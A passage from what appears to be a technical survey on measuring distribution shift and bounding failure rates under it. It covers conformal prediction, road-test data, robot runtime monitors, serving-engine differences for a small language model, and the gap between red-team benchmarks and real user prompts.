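The pairs of ε and ρ that gave exactly 90% coverage form a curve, along which a larger ε makes up for a smaller ρ. On this curve, the sets contained roughly 7 of the 182 species. Increasing either radius from there kept coverage valid but made the sets needlessly large.

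Because the score is a logarithm, adding ε to the threshold divides the minimum probability for including a species by a fixed factor. A threshold of 3 includes every species to which the model gives a probability of at least 5%, and adding ε = 2, the largest value tried, lowers that minimum to 0.7%. This allows for a shift that divides the model's probability for the correct species by 7.4 in every photograph.

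Finding the curve required correct labels from the new cameras, so it doesn't show how to choose the radii beforehand. It does give a lower bound on the shift, because if a pair of radii gives less than 90% coverage, the distribution of the new cameras' scores lies outside that ball, apart from sampling error. Adequate coverage doesn't show that the distribution lies inside the ball, since coverage at one threshold can be adequate while the rest of the distribution has moved much further. Aolaritei and colleagues say that a way to estimate the two radii automatically would be very useful.

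### Artificial corruption as a contrast

Experimenters control the size of an artificial shift. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of ball to ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with noise, blur or fog added at five levels of severity. They set thresholds on 1,000 clean pictures and tested on corrupted versions of the other 49,000, with a target of 90% coverage.

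For the mildest motion blur, standard sets covered the right label 87.4% of the time. The two-radius method, with ε = 0.002 and ρ = 0.02, reached 90.7%, and the median set grew from 1.8 to 2.5 of the 1,000 classes. These values of ε can't be compared with those for iWildCam, because the score here is one minus the model's probability, so an ε of 0.002 is a change of 0.2 percentage points in that probability.

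The 90.7% coverage is an average over many random draws of the calibration pictures, and coverage was below 90% in about a quarter of the draws. A stricter version of the method, which raises the threshold further to allow for an unlucky draw, reached 90% in all 200 draws. Its median set size was 6.8 classes.

Long and colleagues chose the radii so that the method would just reach 90% coverage at the lowest severity, and the same radii failed as severity increased. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, standard sets covered only 50%. The miss rate rose from 10% to 50%, which implies a total variation of at least 0.40, a KL divergence of at least 0.51 and a chi-square of at least 1.78. Since ρ has to stay below 0.1, ε would have to account for most of a shift this large. Because the score can't exceed 1, even a small increase in ε can raise the threshold enough that the set includes every class.

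### Whether a larger distance means more failures

A larger radius always gives a higher bound, but a larger measured distance doesn't reliably go with more failures. Guillory and colleagues tested this on a range of ImageNet classifiers. They measured the distance between each classifier's internal features on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on shifted ones, using several standard measures. These included the Fréchet distance, which is the W₂ distance calculated from means and covariances alone, and how well a second classifier could tell the two sets apart. Using artificial corruptions, they fitted a line that predicted accuracy loss from distance, then used it to predict the loss on natural shifts such as ImageNetV2 and a set of sketches.

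Most of the measures worked reasonably well on kinds of corruption not used in the fitting, but on natural shifts they did worse than taking the model's average confidence as its accuracy. The fall in average confidence from one dataset to the other predicted the losses much better, although it isn't a distance between the pictures. This fits the results on ImageNet-C, where coverage fell steadily as severity increased. Making a corruption more severe increases both the distance and the harm, but a distance learned from blur and noise doesn't carry over to sketches.

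The table from Ye and colleagues shows no clear pattern between shift and accuracy either. Camelyon17 has the highest estimated diversity shift and the highest accuracy in the target, while Office-Home has one of the lowest shifts and only middling accuracy. The comparison is crude because the tasks differ in difficulty, with two classes in Camelyon17 and 65 in Office-Home. Ye and colleagues warn that the size of a shift doesn't indicate how hard it is to generalise across it. They use their two shift estimates to judge which training methods are likely to help.

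Camelyon17 also allows a fairer comparison, between two models that apparently face the same shift. The networks that Koh and colleagues trained misclassified 29.7% of slides from the new hospital. Ye and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and their model misclassified only 5.3%. The distance between the hospitals depends only on the slides, so it can't explain the difference. If the second model also misclassified about 5% of slides from the source hospitals, a KL ball of radius 0.24, the smallest that could include the new hospital, would allow it an error rate of up to 26%, about five times its actual rate.

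Driving data give a similar result for one model and two shifts. Long and colleagues used a simple rule that predicts a vehicle's position six seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and direction. They compared its errors in Boston and Singapore, and on vehicles that drove straight and vehicles that turned. In both comparisons, total variation is 1, its maximum, if each record includes the city or the manoeuvre, because that identifies the record's group.

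The 90th percentile of the error was 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. It rose from 20.2 metres for straight driving to 29.7 for turning, and a margin set to cover 90% of the straight drivers covered only 66.9% of the turning ones. The error distributions for straight driving and turning differ by a total variation of at least 0.23 and a KL divergence of at least 0.20, while the distances between the two cities' error distributions may be close to zero. Distances between error distributions therefore distinguish the harmful shift from the harmless one here, but measuring them requires outcomes from the target.

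A second shift can reduce the harm done by a first. In *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) added coloured squares to training pictures, with colours that partly predicted the label, then tested the models on pictures where the colours no longer matched the labels. The models had learned to rely on the squares even when colour and label were only weakly correlated. When the test pictures also showed kinds of object the models had never seen, the models relied less on the squares, although these pictures were further from the training data.

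## From test conditions to deployment

For a vehicle, a robot or a chatbot that might help someone cause harm, events that are rare in testing matter more than average accuracy. Few researchers have measured how much the conditions in which such systems are used differ from those in which they are tested. The radii published for robots compare one simulation with another, but a 2026 study of road tests uses real driving.

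### Road tests in different weeks and regions

Developers of automated vehicles compare software versions by driving them on public roads. Traffic differs from one test to the next, so a new version can look better just because it drove in easier traffic. Lu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi, measured how much the traffic changes when the software stays the same. Their main dataset has about 177,000 recordings of another road user cutting in front of the test vehicle, each 10 to 15 seconds long.

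Each recording covers the movements of up to 128 road users and the layout of the road. One neural network compresses it into 64 numbers, and a second predicts from those numbers which week or region the recording came from. Twice the amount by which the second network's accuracy exceeds chance is a lower bound on total variation. The last two columns use the lower bounds 2d² and 4d², where d is the total variation.

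| Comparison | Classifier accuracy | Minimum total variation | Minimum KL | Minimum chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, same region | 53.3% ± 0.9 | 0.067 ± 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Two regions, same week | 66.5% ± 0.6 | 0.330 ± 0.013 | 0.218 | 0.436 |

The floors depend on the classifier. When Lu and colleagues varied its type, size and training data, the average accuracy in each group of tests ranged from 64.1% to 70.9% between regions, which gives floors of 0.28 to 0.42. Between weeks, the floors ranged from 0.05 to 0.15. The true distances are probably larger than these floors, because compression discards detail.

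Lu and colleagues study a mild failure, counting an event whenever a company measure of driving discomfort exceeds a threshold. Events occurred in 6.24% of cut-ins in one period and 6.08% in the other, a difference of 0.0016. A total variation ball with a radius of 0.067 would have allowed the rate to reach 12.9%.

A second dataset covers all kinds of driving, with about 90,000 recordings a day. The event rate was 1.10% on the first day, 1.15% on the second and 1.18% on the third, all with the same software version. If an old version had been tested on the first day and an equally good new one on the third, the new one would have looked 7% worse. Part of that gap may be chance, since it is only about 1.5 standard errors if the recordings are independent.

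To make such comparisons fairer, Lu and colleagues look for kinds of scenario more common in one dataset than the other. Between weeks, they found changes in how common U-turns, cut-ins by large vehicles and braking near temporary roadworks were. They then weight the source recordings of each kind by its share in the target divided by its share in the source. Suppose U-turns make up 2% of scenarios in one week and 4% in the next, and events occur in 30% of U-turns and 5% of other scenarios. The event rate rises from 5.5% to 6.0%. Giving the first week's U-turns a weight of 2 and dividing by the total weight changes that week's rate to 5.98%.

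On the all-driving data, this correction cut the relative error in predicting the later days' rates from 4.2% and 6.5% to 0.6% and 1.0%. Each day's rate has a sampling error of about 3%, so some of that accuracy was probably luck. The method also assumes there is no conditional shift, meaning that among scenarios with the same 64 numbers, events are equally likely in both datasets.

The correction has two further limits for safety work. Lu and colleagues don't apply it when the classifier separates the datasets too easily, and the two regions are well past their cut-off. Also, if a failure never occurred in the source recordings, its estimated rate is zero however the recordings are weighted. A failure that occurs once in a million recordings would usually not appear in a day's 90,000.

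### Robots in simulation

A runtime monitor watches a system while it operates and predicts whether it is about to break a requirement. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) presents monitors whose guarantees hold throughout an f-divergence ball. Each monitor predicts the rest of a trajectory and the margin by which the trajectory will meet the requirement, then lowers that margin by a high quantile of the prediction errors on source runs. With the correction for shift, the true margin is at least the lowered margin with probability 80% for any target in the ball.

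Zhao and colleagues' theory assumes the radius is known. To validate the method, they estimated the radius using total variation between the source and target distributions of the prediction errors. They smoothed the errors of 800 to 1,000 runs from each distribution into a density and integrated the difference. The resulting estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. In practice, they suggest treating the radius as a tuning parameter.

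One example starts from a single simulated flight of an F-16 aircraft. The source adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the height at each time step, and the target uses a standard deviation of 3.5. The aircraft must stay above 60 feet. The estimated radius was 0.142.

That figure describes only the errors. The total variation between whole trajectories is about 0.74, because noise that is independent over 106 time steps makes the two kinds of flight much easier to tell apart. The radius must stay below the allowed failure probability, here 0.2, so the monitor gives a useful guarantee with the radius for errors but none with the radius for trajectories.

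In the other example, a simulated Franka robot arm picks up a small box, carries it past a human inspector at a limited speed and puts it down. The source places the box at random in a square 20 centimetres wide, and the target shifts the square by 1 centimetre along each axis. The estimated radii were 0.051 for one monitor and 0.076 for two others. The total variation between the source and target starting positions alone is 0.0975, and their KL divergence is infinite because some target positions lie outside the source square.

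The guarantees were useful at the 80% coverage level Zhao and colleagues chose. The robust monitors reached it in both examples, while the simplest uncorrected monitor fell short on the aircraft. At a radius of 0.142, the correction replaces the 80% quantile of the errors with the 94.2% quantile. This requires at least 17 source runs, and Zhao and colleagues had 2,000.

An earlier monitor divided the allowed failure probability among the predicted time steps. With 13 steps, that design would have tolerated a radius of only 0.015, less than the arm's 0.076. Zhao and colleagues avoid the division by using the largest scaled error over all steps as a single score.

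Both examples compare two settings of a simulator, so neither measures the shift from simulator to real robot, which Zhao and colleagues give as a motivation. Measuring that shift would require real runs, and someone with 800 real runs could use them to set the monitor's threshold directly, without a radius.

### Planning when other road users change

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner for a vehicle moving among other agents. The planner predicts the agents' paths, draws a safety region around each prediction and avoids those regions. If the agents start behaving differently, the predictions get worse and the regions become too small.

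The planner first reduces the shift by measuring how fast the other agents are moving sideways and passing that speed to a diffusion model, which generates typical prediction errors for those conditions. A radius then covers the remaining gap between generated and real errors. It is measured in W∞, the strictest Wasserstein distance, which gives the Lévy–Prokhorov ball from the last section with the freely moving fraction set to zero.

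Rahaman and colleagues tested ten environments that draw the other agents' destinations from non-overlapping strips. If the trajectory record includes the destination, total variation between any two environments is 1, so an f-divergence between trajectories can't show which environments are closer to each other.

They either estimate the radius from a small sample of target errors or calculate it from the diffusion model's training error, using a published bound on W₂. They don't report the resulting values. The calculation doesn't establish the radius that the guarantee needs, because W₂ can be much smaller than W∞. If one error in 10,000 moves by 100 units and the rest don't move, W₂ is 1 and W∞ is 100.

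With either radius, the planner met its 90% coverage target and had almost no collisions in all ten environments. A planner calibrated once on the original environment often violated the safety requirement when it couldn't replan along the way, and using generated errors without a radius also led to violations. The experiments used a simulator with two other agents, and a road vehicle needs far higher reliability than the 90% target.

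### When one draw is a whole hour

A radius is also hard to choose because the size of a shift can depend on the time of day. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (Tonguz and Taschin, 2025) compares how vehicles at one intersection in Orem, Utah, divided among its eight traffic movements at different hours, based on real traffic counts. It measures the shift by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is a lower bound on total variation. The distance from the 7–8 am distribution was 0.032 at 9–10 am and 0.069 at 5–6 pm.

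A traffic-light controller trained on the early hour was run in a simulator fed with the real counts. The share of vehicles that got through within the hour fell from 98% in the early hour to 66% at 5–6 pm. The total number of vehicles also changed, so the new mix of movements caused only part of the drop.

The share of vehicles left waiting rose from 2% to 34%, though a radius of 0.069 seems to allow at most 9%. The bound doesn't apply because the radius compares single vehicles, and whether one vehicle gets through depends on all the others. The radius has to be measured on the same unit as the failure, which here is a whole hour of traffic. Two hours with several thousand vehicles each are much easier to tell apart than two single vehicles.

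### One language model on two engines

The unit matters just as much for a language model, which writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. They ran one copy on vLLM and the other on SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. The copies had identical weights, but the programs differ in how they group requests and carry out the arithmetic.

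If π(x) and μ(x) are the probabilities that the two engines give to a complete answer x, then

total variation = average of |π(x) − μ(x)| / (π(x) + μ(x))

where half of the answers come from each engine. An answer that is three times as likely on one engine as on the other contributes 0.5, and an answer that one engine can't produce contributes 1. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the estimate needs no density model. Constants aside, an error of 0.05 on 500-token answers takes on the order of 200,000 probability queries. With sampled tokens alone and 20 candidates per step, the corresponding figure is about two billion.

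The engines' own scoring functions follow a different code path from generation and gave biased probabilities. Price and colleagues therefore replayed each answer through the engine, forced it to output the recorded tokens and noted each token's probability. They also repeated the queries and averaged the results, because random noise in the probabilities makes the distance look larger than it is.

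For a prompt asking for a story about a robot learning to paint, total variation was 0.586 at 500 tokens. It grew with answer length, and its spread across six prompts was about as large as the distance itself. Scoring the same answers in batches of 256 requests instead of 512 gave 0.363, and batches of 1,024 gave 0.423.

KL divergence and chi-square were both infinite because each engine chose every token from its 20 most likely candidates and gave all others a probability of zero. A tiny numerical difference can rank a token 20th on one engine and 21st on the other, which makes any answer containing that token impossible on the second engine. Such answers contributed roughly 0.29, about half of the estimate. If mismatches were spread evenly, one token in 1,500 would be enough to produce that figure over 500 tokens. Sampling from all tokens would make both divergences finite, but they could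 still be large.

Within a total variation radius of 0.586, a one-in-a-million harmful answer could become more likely than not, even though nobody had changed the model. There is no obvious reason for rounding differences to make harmful answers more likely, but a total variation ball includes that case. The distance is smaller for a failure that depends only on the first few tokens, because total variation grows with length.

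### Test prompts and user prompts

Developers use collections of specially written prompts to test whether a language model refuses dangerous requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two of these collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of conversations between people and chatbots. Pairs of benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 by wording and 0.19 by a neural network's representation of meaning. Pairs made up of a benchmark prompt and a real query averaged 0.057 by wording and 0.055 by meaning.

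The same comparison used sliced Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy, a distance based on differences between averages. The reported distances were 0.014 to 0.020 from the benchmarks to the real queries, and 0.014 to 0.022 between the two benchmarks. Projections shrink distances in high dimensions, so these small numbers can reflect larger shifts. If they are sliced W₁ distances between the neural representations, which have 384 dimensions and usually length 1, then shifting every prompt's representation by the same vector of length 0.42 would give about 0.017.

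These figures don't give a failure bound, because nobody has measured how far ordinary prompts are from prompts that make a model fail. They may also cover the wrong users, since most people in a public chat log are not trying to cause harm. The paper warns that its measurements don't bound the distance to real attacks, which could closely resemble the benchmarks.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares the user prompts a model was trained on with those it received after release. It uses four measures, including perplexity, which reflects how poorly a language model fitted to the earlier prompts predicts the later ones. Prompts shifted significantly over time, between groups of users and between regions. The paper doesn't show how well a set of safety tests represents ordinary use.

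### A failure rate of one in a million

The table collects the total variation figures.

| What was compared | Origin of the data | Total variation | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins, two weeks | Real vehicles | 0.067 | Lower bound |
| Cut-ins, two regions | Real vehicles | 0.330 | Lower bound |
| Movements at an intersection, morning and evening | Real counts | 0.069 | Lower bound |
| Prediction errors, F-16 | Simulation | 0.142 | Estimate |
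| Prediction errors, robot arm | Simulation | 0.051 and 0.076 | Estimate |
| 500-token answers, two engines | Real serving software, one prompt | 0.586 | Estimate |

The road tests provide the best radius for a safety case because they compare real conditions, hold the software fixed and use recordings short enough to contain a single dangerous event. Suppose the vehicle fails in one cut-in in a million under the source distribution. If a total variation ball is large enough to include the next week's distribution, its worst-case failure probability is at least 0.067, or one cut-in in 15. With the KL and chi-square floors as radii, the corresponding bounds are 0.0014 and 0.00013. For a shift to another region, the total variation, KL and chi-square bounds are 0.33, 0.024 and 0.00066.

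Even the lowest of these, chi-square for the next week, is more than 100 times the source rate.

Better measurement of total variation wouldn't help much. To guarantee that the failure rate no more than doubles, the total variation radius would have to be one in a million or less. Measuring a classifier's advantage that precisely, at 95% confidence, would take a test set of about four trillion recordings, and the result would still be only a lower bound on total variation.

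## Bounds that replace the full ball

A ball limits the size of a shift but not its direction, so one large enough to contain a real shift also contains far worse targets. For example, the ball needed to include the worst group of online comments in WILDS also allowed a rare failure to become thousands of times more common than any change in the mix of groups could make it.

A lower bound has to rule out some of these targets, which requires either target data or an assumption about how the target differs from the source.

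### Unlabelled inputs and a smaller ball

Inputs often arrive before outcomes do. A hospital has its new scans before anyone has confirmed the diagnoses, so an analyst can estimate the covariate shift and keep a worst case only for the conditional shift. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, build prediction sets this way:

1. Train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and turn its probabilities into an estimate of the input density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x).
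2. Weight each source case by w(x) and compute the weighted failure rate, p_w.
3. Choose a radius ρ for the divergence between the outcome distributions in the target and the source, given the same input.

The bound on the target failure rate is then the largest q that satisfies

p_w f(q/p_w) + (1 − p_w) f((1 − q)/(1 − p_w)) ≤ ρ

This is the two-coin formula with p_w in place of p. For prediction sets, a failure is a miss. Ai and Ren choose an acceptable miss rate on the target and solve for the weighted miss rate needed on the source. At a KL radius of 0.01, 90% coverage on the target requires 93.7% weighted coverage on the source.

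The method needs three things besides the unlabelled inputs. The radius must hold for almost every input, so a single type of person whose outcomes change a great deal can violate this condition. The target must contain no inputs that the source could never produce. The weights must also be accurate, since at the radius above, an average error of 0.1 in the weights can reduce coverage by up to about 6 points. Ai and Ren also give a version that adds a model of the scores, and its loss of coverage depends on the product of the errors in the weight model and the score model.

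They first tested the method on synthetic data with 50 features and a known conditional KL divergence of 0.01. In the largest shift, the means of two features moved by 0.8 standard deviations, which is a covariate KL divergence of 0.64. A full ball then needs a radius of 0.65, and keeping 90% coverage within it requires a source miss rate of about 0.00006, or one in 17,000. A sample of 1,000 calibration points is too small to find the threshold for that rate, so the full ball often gave intervals of infinite length. The separate treatment gave finite intervals with coverage close to 90%.

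Ai and Ren tested their method on a natural shift in the census income task, with New York as the source and South Dakota as the target. They drew 2,000 people from each state, repeated the draw 100 times and aimed for 80% coverage at KL radii from 0.005 to 0.04. Standard prediction sets fell short of 80%, and so did sets that corrected only for the covariate shift, though by less. Sets built for the full ball were larger and covered far more than 80%. Ai and Ren's method came close to 80% over a wide range of radii, both here and on a study of how people share COVID-19 headlines and its replication.

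These radii are small, and the unlabelled data do not confirm them. In the census results described earlier, conditional shift accounted for about 6.4 points of the accuracy that a California income model lost in South Dakota. A loss of that size implies a conditional KL divergence of at least 0.008, so the smallest radius tried would have been too small for that pair of states. Ai and Ren suggest estimating the radius from a few labelled target cases, or showing results for several radii and letting the user choose. The psychology experiments offer another guide for settings where the observed and unobserved shifts tend to be of similar strength.

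### The largest plausible disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, do without a radius. They start from an identity. If the correct label for an input is the same in both datasets, then

target error = source error + (disagreement with the correct labels on the target − disagreement with them on the source)

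The last bracket is unknown without target labels, so they replace the correct labels with the most damaging plausible alternative. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and to disagree with it on target inputs. The bound, computed on held-out data, is

source error + critic's disagreement on target − critic's disagreement on source + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ)/(2 n_S n_T))

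where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target items and δ is the accepted chance of error. Suppose the model errs on 5% of source items, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source items and 22% of target items. With 10,000 items from each and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.034 and the bound is 28.4%.

The critic's extra disagreement on the target can't exceed the total variation distance between the two sets of inputs, because disagreement is an event and that distance limits the change in any event's probability. Apart from sampling error, the bound is therefore never looser than that of a total variation ball with the true radius. Finding such an event normally gives only a lower bound on the distance. Rosenfeld and Garg can use it in an upper bound on error because they assume that the correct labels would show no more extra disagreement with the model than the critic does.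 They restrict the critic to linear functions of the network's features or outputs, reasoning that the correct labels weren't chosen adversarially, so some simple critic should show more extra disagreement than they do.

The bound was tested on 11 image benchmarks, including the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and tissue slides, and compared with methods that predict accuracy from the model's confidence. The table gives the share of shifts for which the true error was no higher than predicted, and the average gap between predicted and true error. The last two columns cover networks trained to make source and target features hard to tell apart.

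| Method | Held | Average gap | Held, matched features | Average gap, matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.0% | 10.9 points | 3.3% | 10.9 points |
| Fall in average confidence | 16.7% | 10.6 points | 1.7% | 10.8 points |
| Confidence threshold | 28.9% | 6.7 points | 13.3% | 8.5 points |
| Critic on all features | 100% | 28.1 points | 100% | 19.2 points |
| Critic on network outputs | 98.9% | 14.9 points | 75.0% | 9.5 points |
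| Critic on outputs, no sampling term | 75.6% | 8.9 points | 43.3% | 6.4 points |

The fall in average confidence, the measure that worked best for Guillory and colleagues, was close on average but underestimated the error in five shifts out of six. The critic's bound almost always held for ordinary networks, and it stayed below 1 even when accuracy fell by 70 points. It held less often for networks trained to match features, because that training removes the differences the critic depends on. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this failure from the bound's assumption.

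They also used target labels to check the assumption afterward. They confirmed it with high probability on more than half of the datasets and found no significant evidence against it on the rest. But all of these datasets are image tasks, in which a picture's correct label stays much the same. The opening identity fails in the census data, where most of the loss comes from people with the same features having different outcomes.

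Two later papers disagree about whether the critic is too harsh or too lenient. Mishra and Liu (2025) argue in *ODD* that it is too harsh where source and target overlap, because training pushes it both to agree and to disagree with the model on the same kind of input. They discount disagreement there and report tighter bounds that still held reliably. The bounds also assume that, within the overlap, the model's errors make up no larger a share of the target than of the source.

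A change in the mix of inputs can break that assumption. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of daytime pictures and 20% of night-time ones, and night-time pictures make up 10% of the source and 40% of the target. Both kinds occur in both datasets, so under the strict definition everything lies in the overlap. The bound is the source error of 3.8% plus the sampling term, while the true target error is 9.2%. In practice, Mishra and Liu weight each target item by the probability that a classifier assigns it to the target. That probability would be 0.8 for a night-time picture, so most of the disagreement on those pictures still counts.

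A computer can't maximise disagreement directly, so it maximises a smooth substitute. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that the existing substitutes, including those of Rosenfeld and Garg and of Mishra and Liu, can miss the true maximum even with unlimited data. Their own substitute found a larger disagreement in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested. Some of the older bounds were therefore lower than a full search would have made them, and the success rate in the table is high partly because real labels are far from the worst case.

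Another response is to limit the model's disagreement with other classifiers during training. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) requires that the model's disagreement with every candidate classifier on the unlabelled target inputs be at most that candidate's error on the labelled source, plus a small margin. If some candidate errs on 2% of the source and 3% of the target, the model's target error is then at most 5% plus the margin. Such a candidate must exist, but it doesn't have to be identified. When the same inputs get different labels in the target, every candidate has a high error on the source or the target, and the bound is weak.

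### Shifts along a chosen transformation

An engineer may know the physical cause of a shift without having any target data. Kumar and colleagues built their Wasserstein certificates for such cases. Their colour shift multiplies each of an image's red, green and blue channels by 2 raised to its own exponent, and the size of the shift is the Euclidean length of the three exponents. Making red 10% stronger in every image gives a distance of 0.14. If the system adds random colour changes with a standard deviation of 1, its accuracy can fall by at most 5.5 points under that shift. If only half of the images change, the distance is 0.07 and the limit is 2.7 points.

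This description also fits other natural shifts, such as a camera with a different white balance, a tinted windscreen, or a change in exposure that affects the whole picture. The size of the shift may vary from picture to picture, since only the average counts. Snow, new kinds of object, a different mix of classes and a new labelling procedure don't fit, because no adjustment of colour turns one picture into the other. Kumar and colleagues list weather, user preferences and facial expressions as problems for future work. Stain differences between hospitals are partly a matter of colour, so they fit in part, but a stain may affect different tissues differently, and a single multiplier for the whole slide can't describe that.

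The radius is also hard to measure, because this distance is infinite between any two collections of different photographs. Justifying a colour radius requires knowledge of the cameras, for instance from photographing the same test card with both.

For some transformations, certified accuracy doesn't depend on the radius. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, and Kumar and colleagues randomise it so that every hue rotation of a picture gives the model the same distribution of inputs. The certified accuracy is then the same for any hue shift. They did the same for colour by giving the model one randomly chosen channel, which gave a certified accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 at any distance. The drawback is any accuracy the model loses by ignoring colour.

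### The smallest shift that does the damage

The stability analysis of Blanchet and colleagues reverses the calculation to find the smallest change to the data that makes a model unacceptable. Two parameters set how much altering records and reweighting them each count toward the size of the change. The analysis gives both that size and the altered dataset, which an expert can inspect and judge likely or unlikely.

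The method needs no target data and no radius, and it compares models well. On the California income data, a network trained on deliberately altered records was the most stable when the method put a low penalty on altering records, and one trained to give more weight to its worst errors was the most stable when the penalty on reweighting was low. Allowing one feature to change at a time shows which features a model is most sensitive to. For income, the indicator for American Indian was among the five most sensitive features in both models tested. The network's accuracy was 82% overall and 72% for the racial group with the lowest accuracy. Training against changes in that one feature improved that group's accuracy more than training against changes in all the racial features.

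The paper doesn't compare these costs with a measured shift, and its combined cost isn't on the same scale as any published distance. The comparison is possible only when reweighting alone is allowed, as in the earlier calculation for Puerto Rico, where the measured floor was well below the shift that would make the model unacceptable. For rare failures, however, a KL divergence of 0.0059 is enough to raise a failure probability from one in a million to one in 1,000, and the floor between two weeks of road tests in the same region was higher, at 0.009.

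### Estimating the lost coverage

More recent work on prediction sets measures the shift in the scores, which are single numbers, and so avoids the difficulties of transport between images. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage by the Wasserstein distance between calibration and test scores. Computing that distance directly requires target labels, because each case's score depends on its correct label.

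Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, bound the coverage gap without labels. A classifier scores every possible label, so the correct label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. Replacing the unknown scores first with the lowest and then with the highest gives two distributions on either side of the true one. The transport distances to these two distributions give a bound on the coverage gap averaged over all coverage levels. This bound is loose when the model gives some label a very low score and another a very high one for nearly every picture. Correia and Louizos therefore also tried a narrower pair, the score of a label drawn from the model's own probabilities and the score of a label drawn at random. The true distribution usually lay between these two, but this is not guaranteed.

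They then reweighted the calibration data to make the bound as small as possible. With a target of 90% and 300 unlabelled target pictures, the results were:

| Method | Camera traps: coverage | Camera traps: species per set | Heaviest corruption: coverage | Heaviest corruption: classes per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.6% | 24 | 29.8% | 3 |
| Estimated density ratio | 80.3% | 26 | 48.2% | 29 |
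| Transport, lowest and highest scores | 85.2% | 38 | 74.7% | 151 |
| Transport, narrower pair | 88.2% | 46 | 84.0% | 266 |
| Target labels known | 90.0% | 52 | 89.7% | 339 |

The corrected sets recovered most of the lost coverage but still fell short of the target, so the reweighting doesn't guarantee coverage. On mild corruptions, coverage exceeded the target, reaching 94.8%. Correia and Louizos warn that reweighting can worsen results when there is little or no shift, and advise testing for shift first.

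*Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) aims for correct coverage at each input instead of on average. It bounds the coverage gap by the Wasserstein distance between the joint distributions of inputs and outcomes, so measuring this bound, too, requires outcomes from the target.

Enabe and Provasi certify the error rate itself, using source data weighted by an estimated density ratio. Their certificate adds a penalty for sampling error and for how far training moved the model from a starting point chosen in advance. An "anytime" version holds at every sample size simultaneously, so a developer may watch the results and stop when they look good. It is looser by a factor that grows only like √(ln ln t) after t samples. In their tests on real tables, the guarantee for a single fixed sample size fell short, while the anytime guarantee held.

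### Whether a rare failure stays rare

Suppose 0.1% of target inputs are of a kind the source never produced. The system may handle all of them correctly or fail on all of them, and the unlabelled inputs look the same either way. Any upper bound on the failure rate that is computed from unlabelled inputs and holds in both cases must therefore be at least 0.001, however many inputs are collected. Lowering it requires an assumption about the new inputs, and there is little evidence to support one for a failure nobody has seen.

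Even when their assumptions hold, most of these methods allow a large rise in the probability of a failure. The table uses the example of a failure with a source probability of one in a million.

| Method and setting | Upper bound in the target |
|---|---|
| Reweighted inputs, conditional KL radius 0.01 | 0.0016 |
| Reweighted inputs, conditional KL radius 0.04 | 0.0053 |
| Critic that finds no extra disagreement, 10,000 items from each dataset | 0.034 |
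| Colour certificate, red 10% stronger, noise of 1 | 0.055 |
| Evenly spread scores, Wasserstein distance 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Hue certificate, any hue shift | 0.000001 |

The first two rows assume that the weighted source rate is also one in a million. The critic's bound is high because of its sampling term, which needs about 11.5 million items from each dataset to fall to 0.001. The certificates that Enabe and Provasi build on have a similar term, about 0.027 for 10,000 unweighted cases at 95% confidence, even for a model fixed in advance. The score-distance bound is high because a small average movement can come entirely from the highest scores. If the top 14% of scores move to the maximum, the average movement is only 0.01, but each of those cases becomes a miss.

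The hue certificate keeps the failure rare because the randomised model behaves exactly the same on the hue-shifted image as on the original. It covers no other kind of shift, and a developer still has to show that the randomised model fails only once in a million cases on the source data.

Unlabelled inputs can help in one other way, by showing how much of the target is new. If there is no conditional shift, then

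q ≤ c p + ν

where ν is the share of target inputs whose density ratio exceeds c. This is the density-ratio cap with an allowance for the inputs that break it. With c = 2, p of one in a million and ν of one in a million, the failure probability stays below three in a million. Three million target inputs with none flagged as unusual would support that value of ν at 95% confidence, and they need no labels. But the detector must flag every input whose ratio exceeds c, and three million source cases without a failure must support the value of p. If the outcome can change for familiar inputs, the bound no longer holds.
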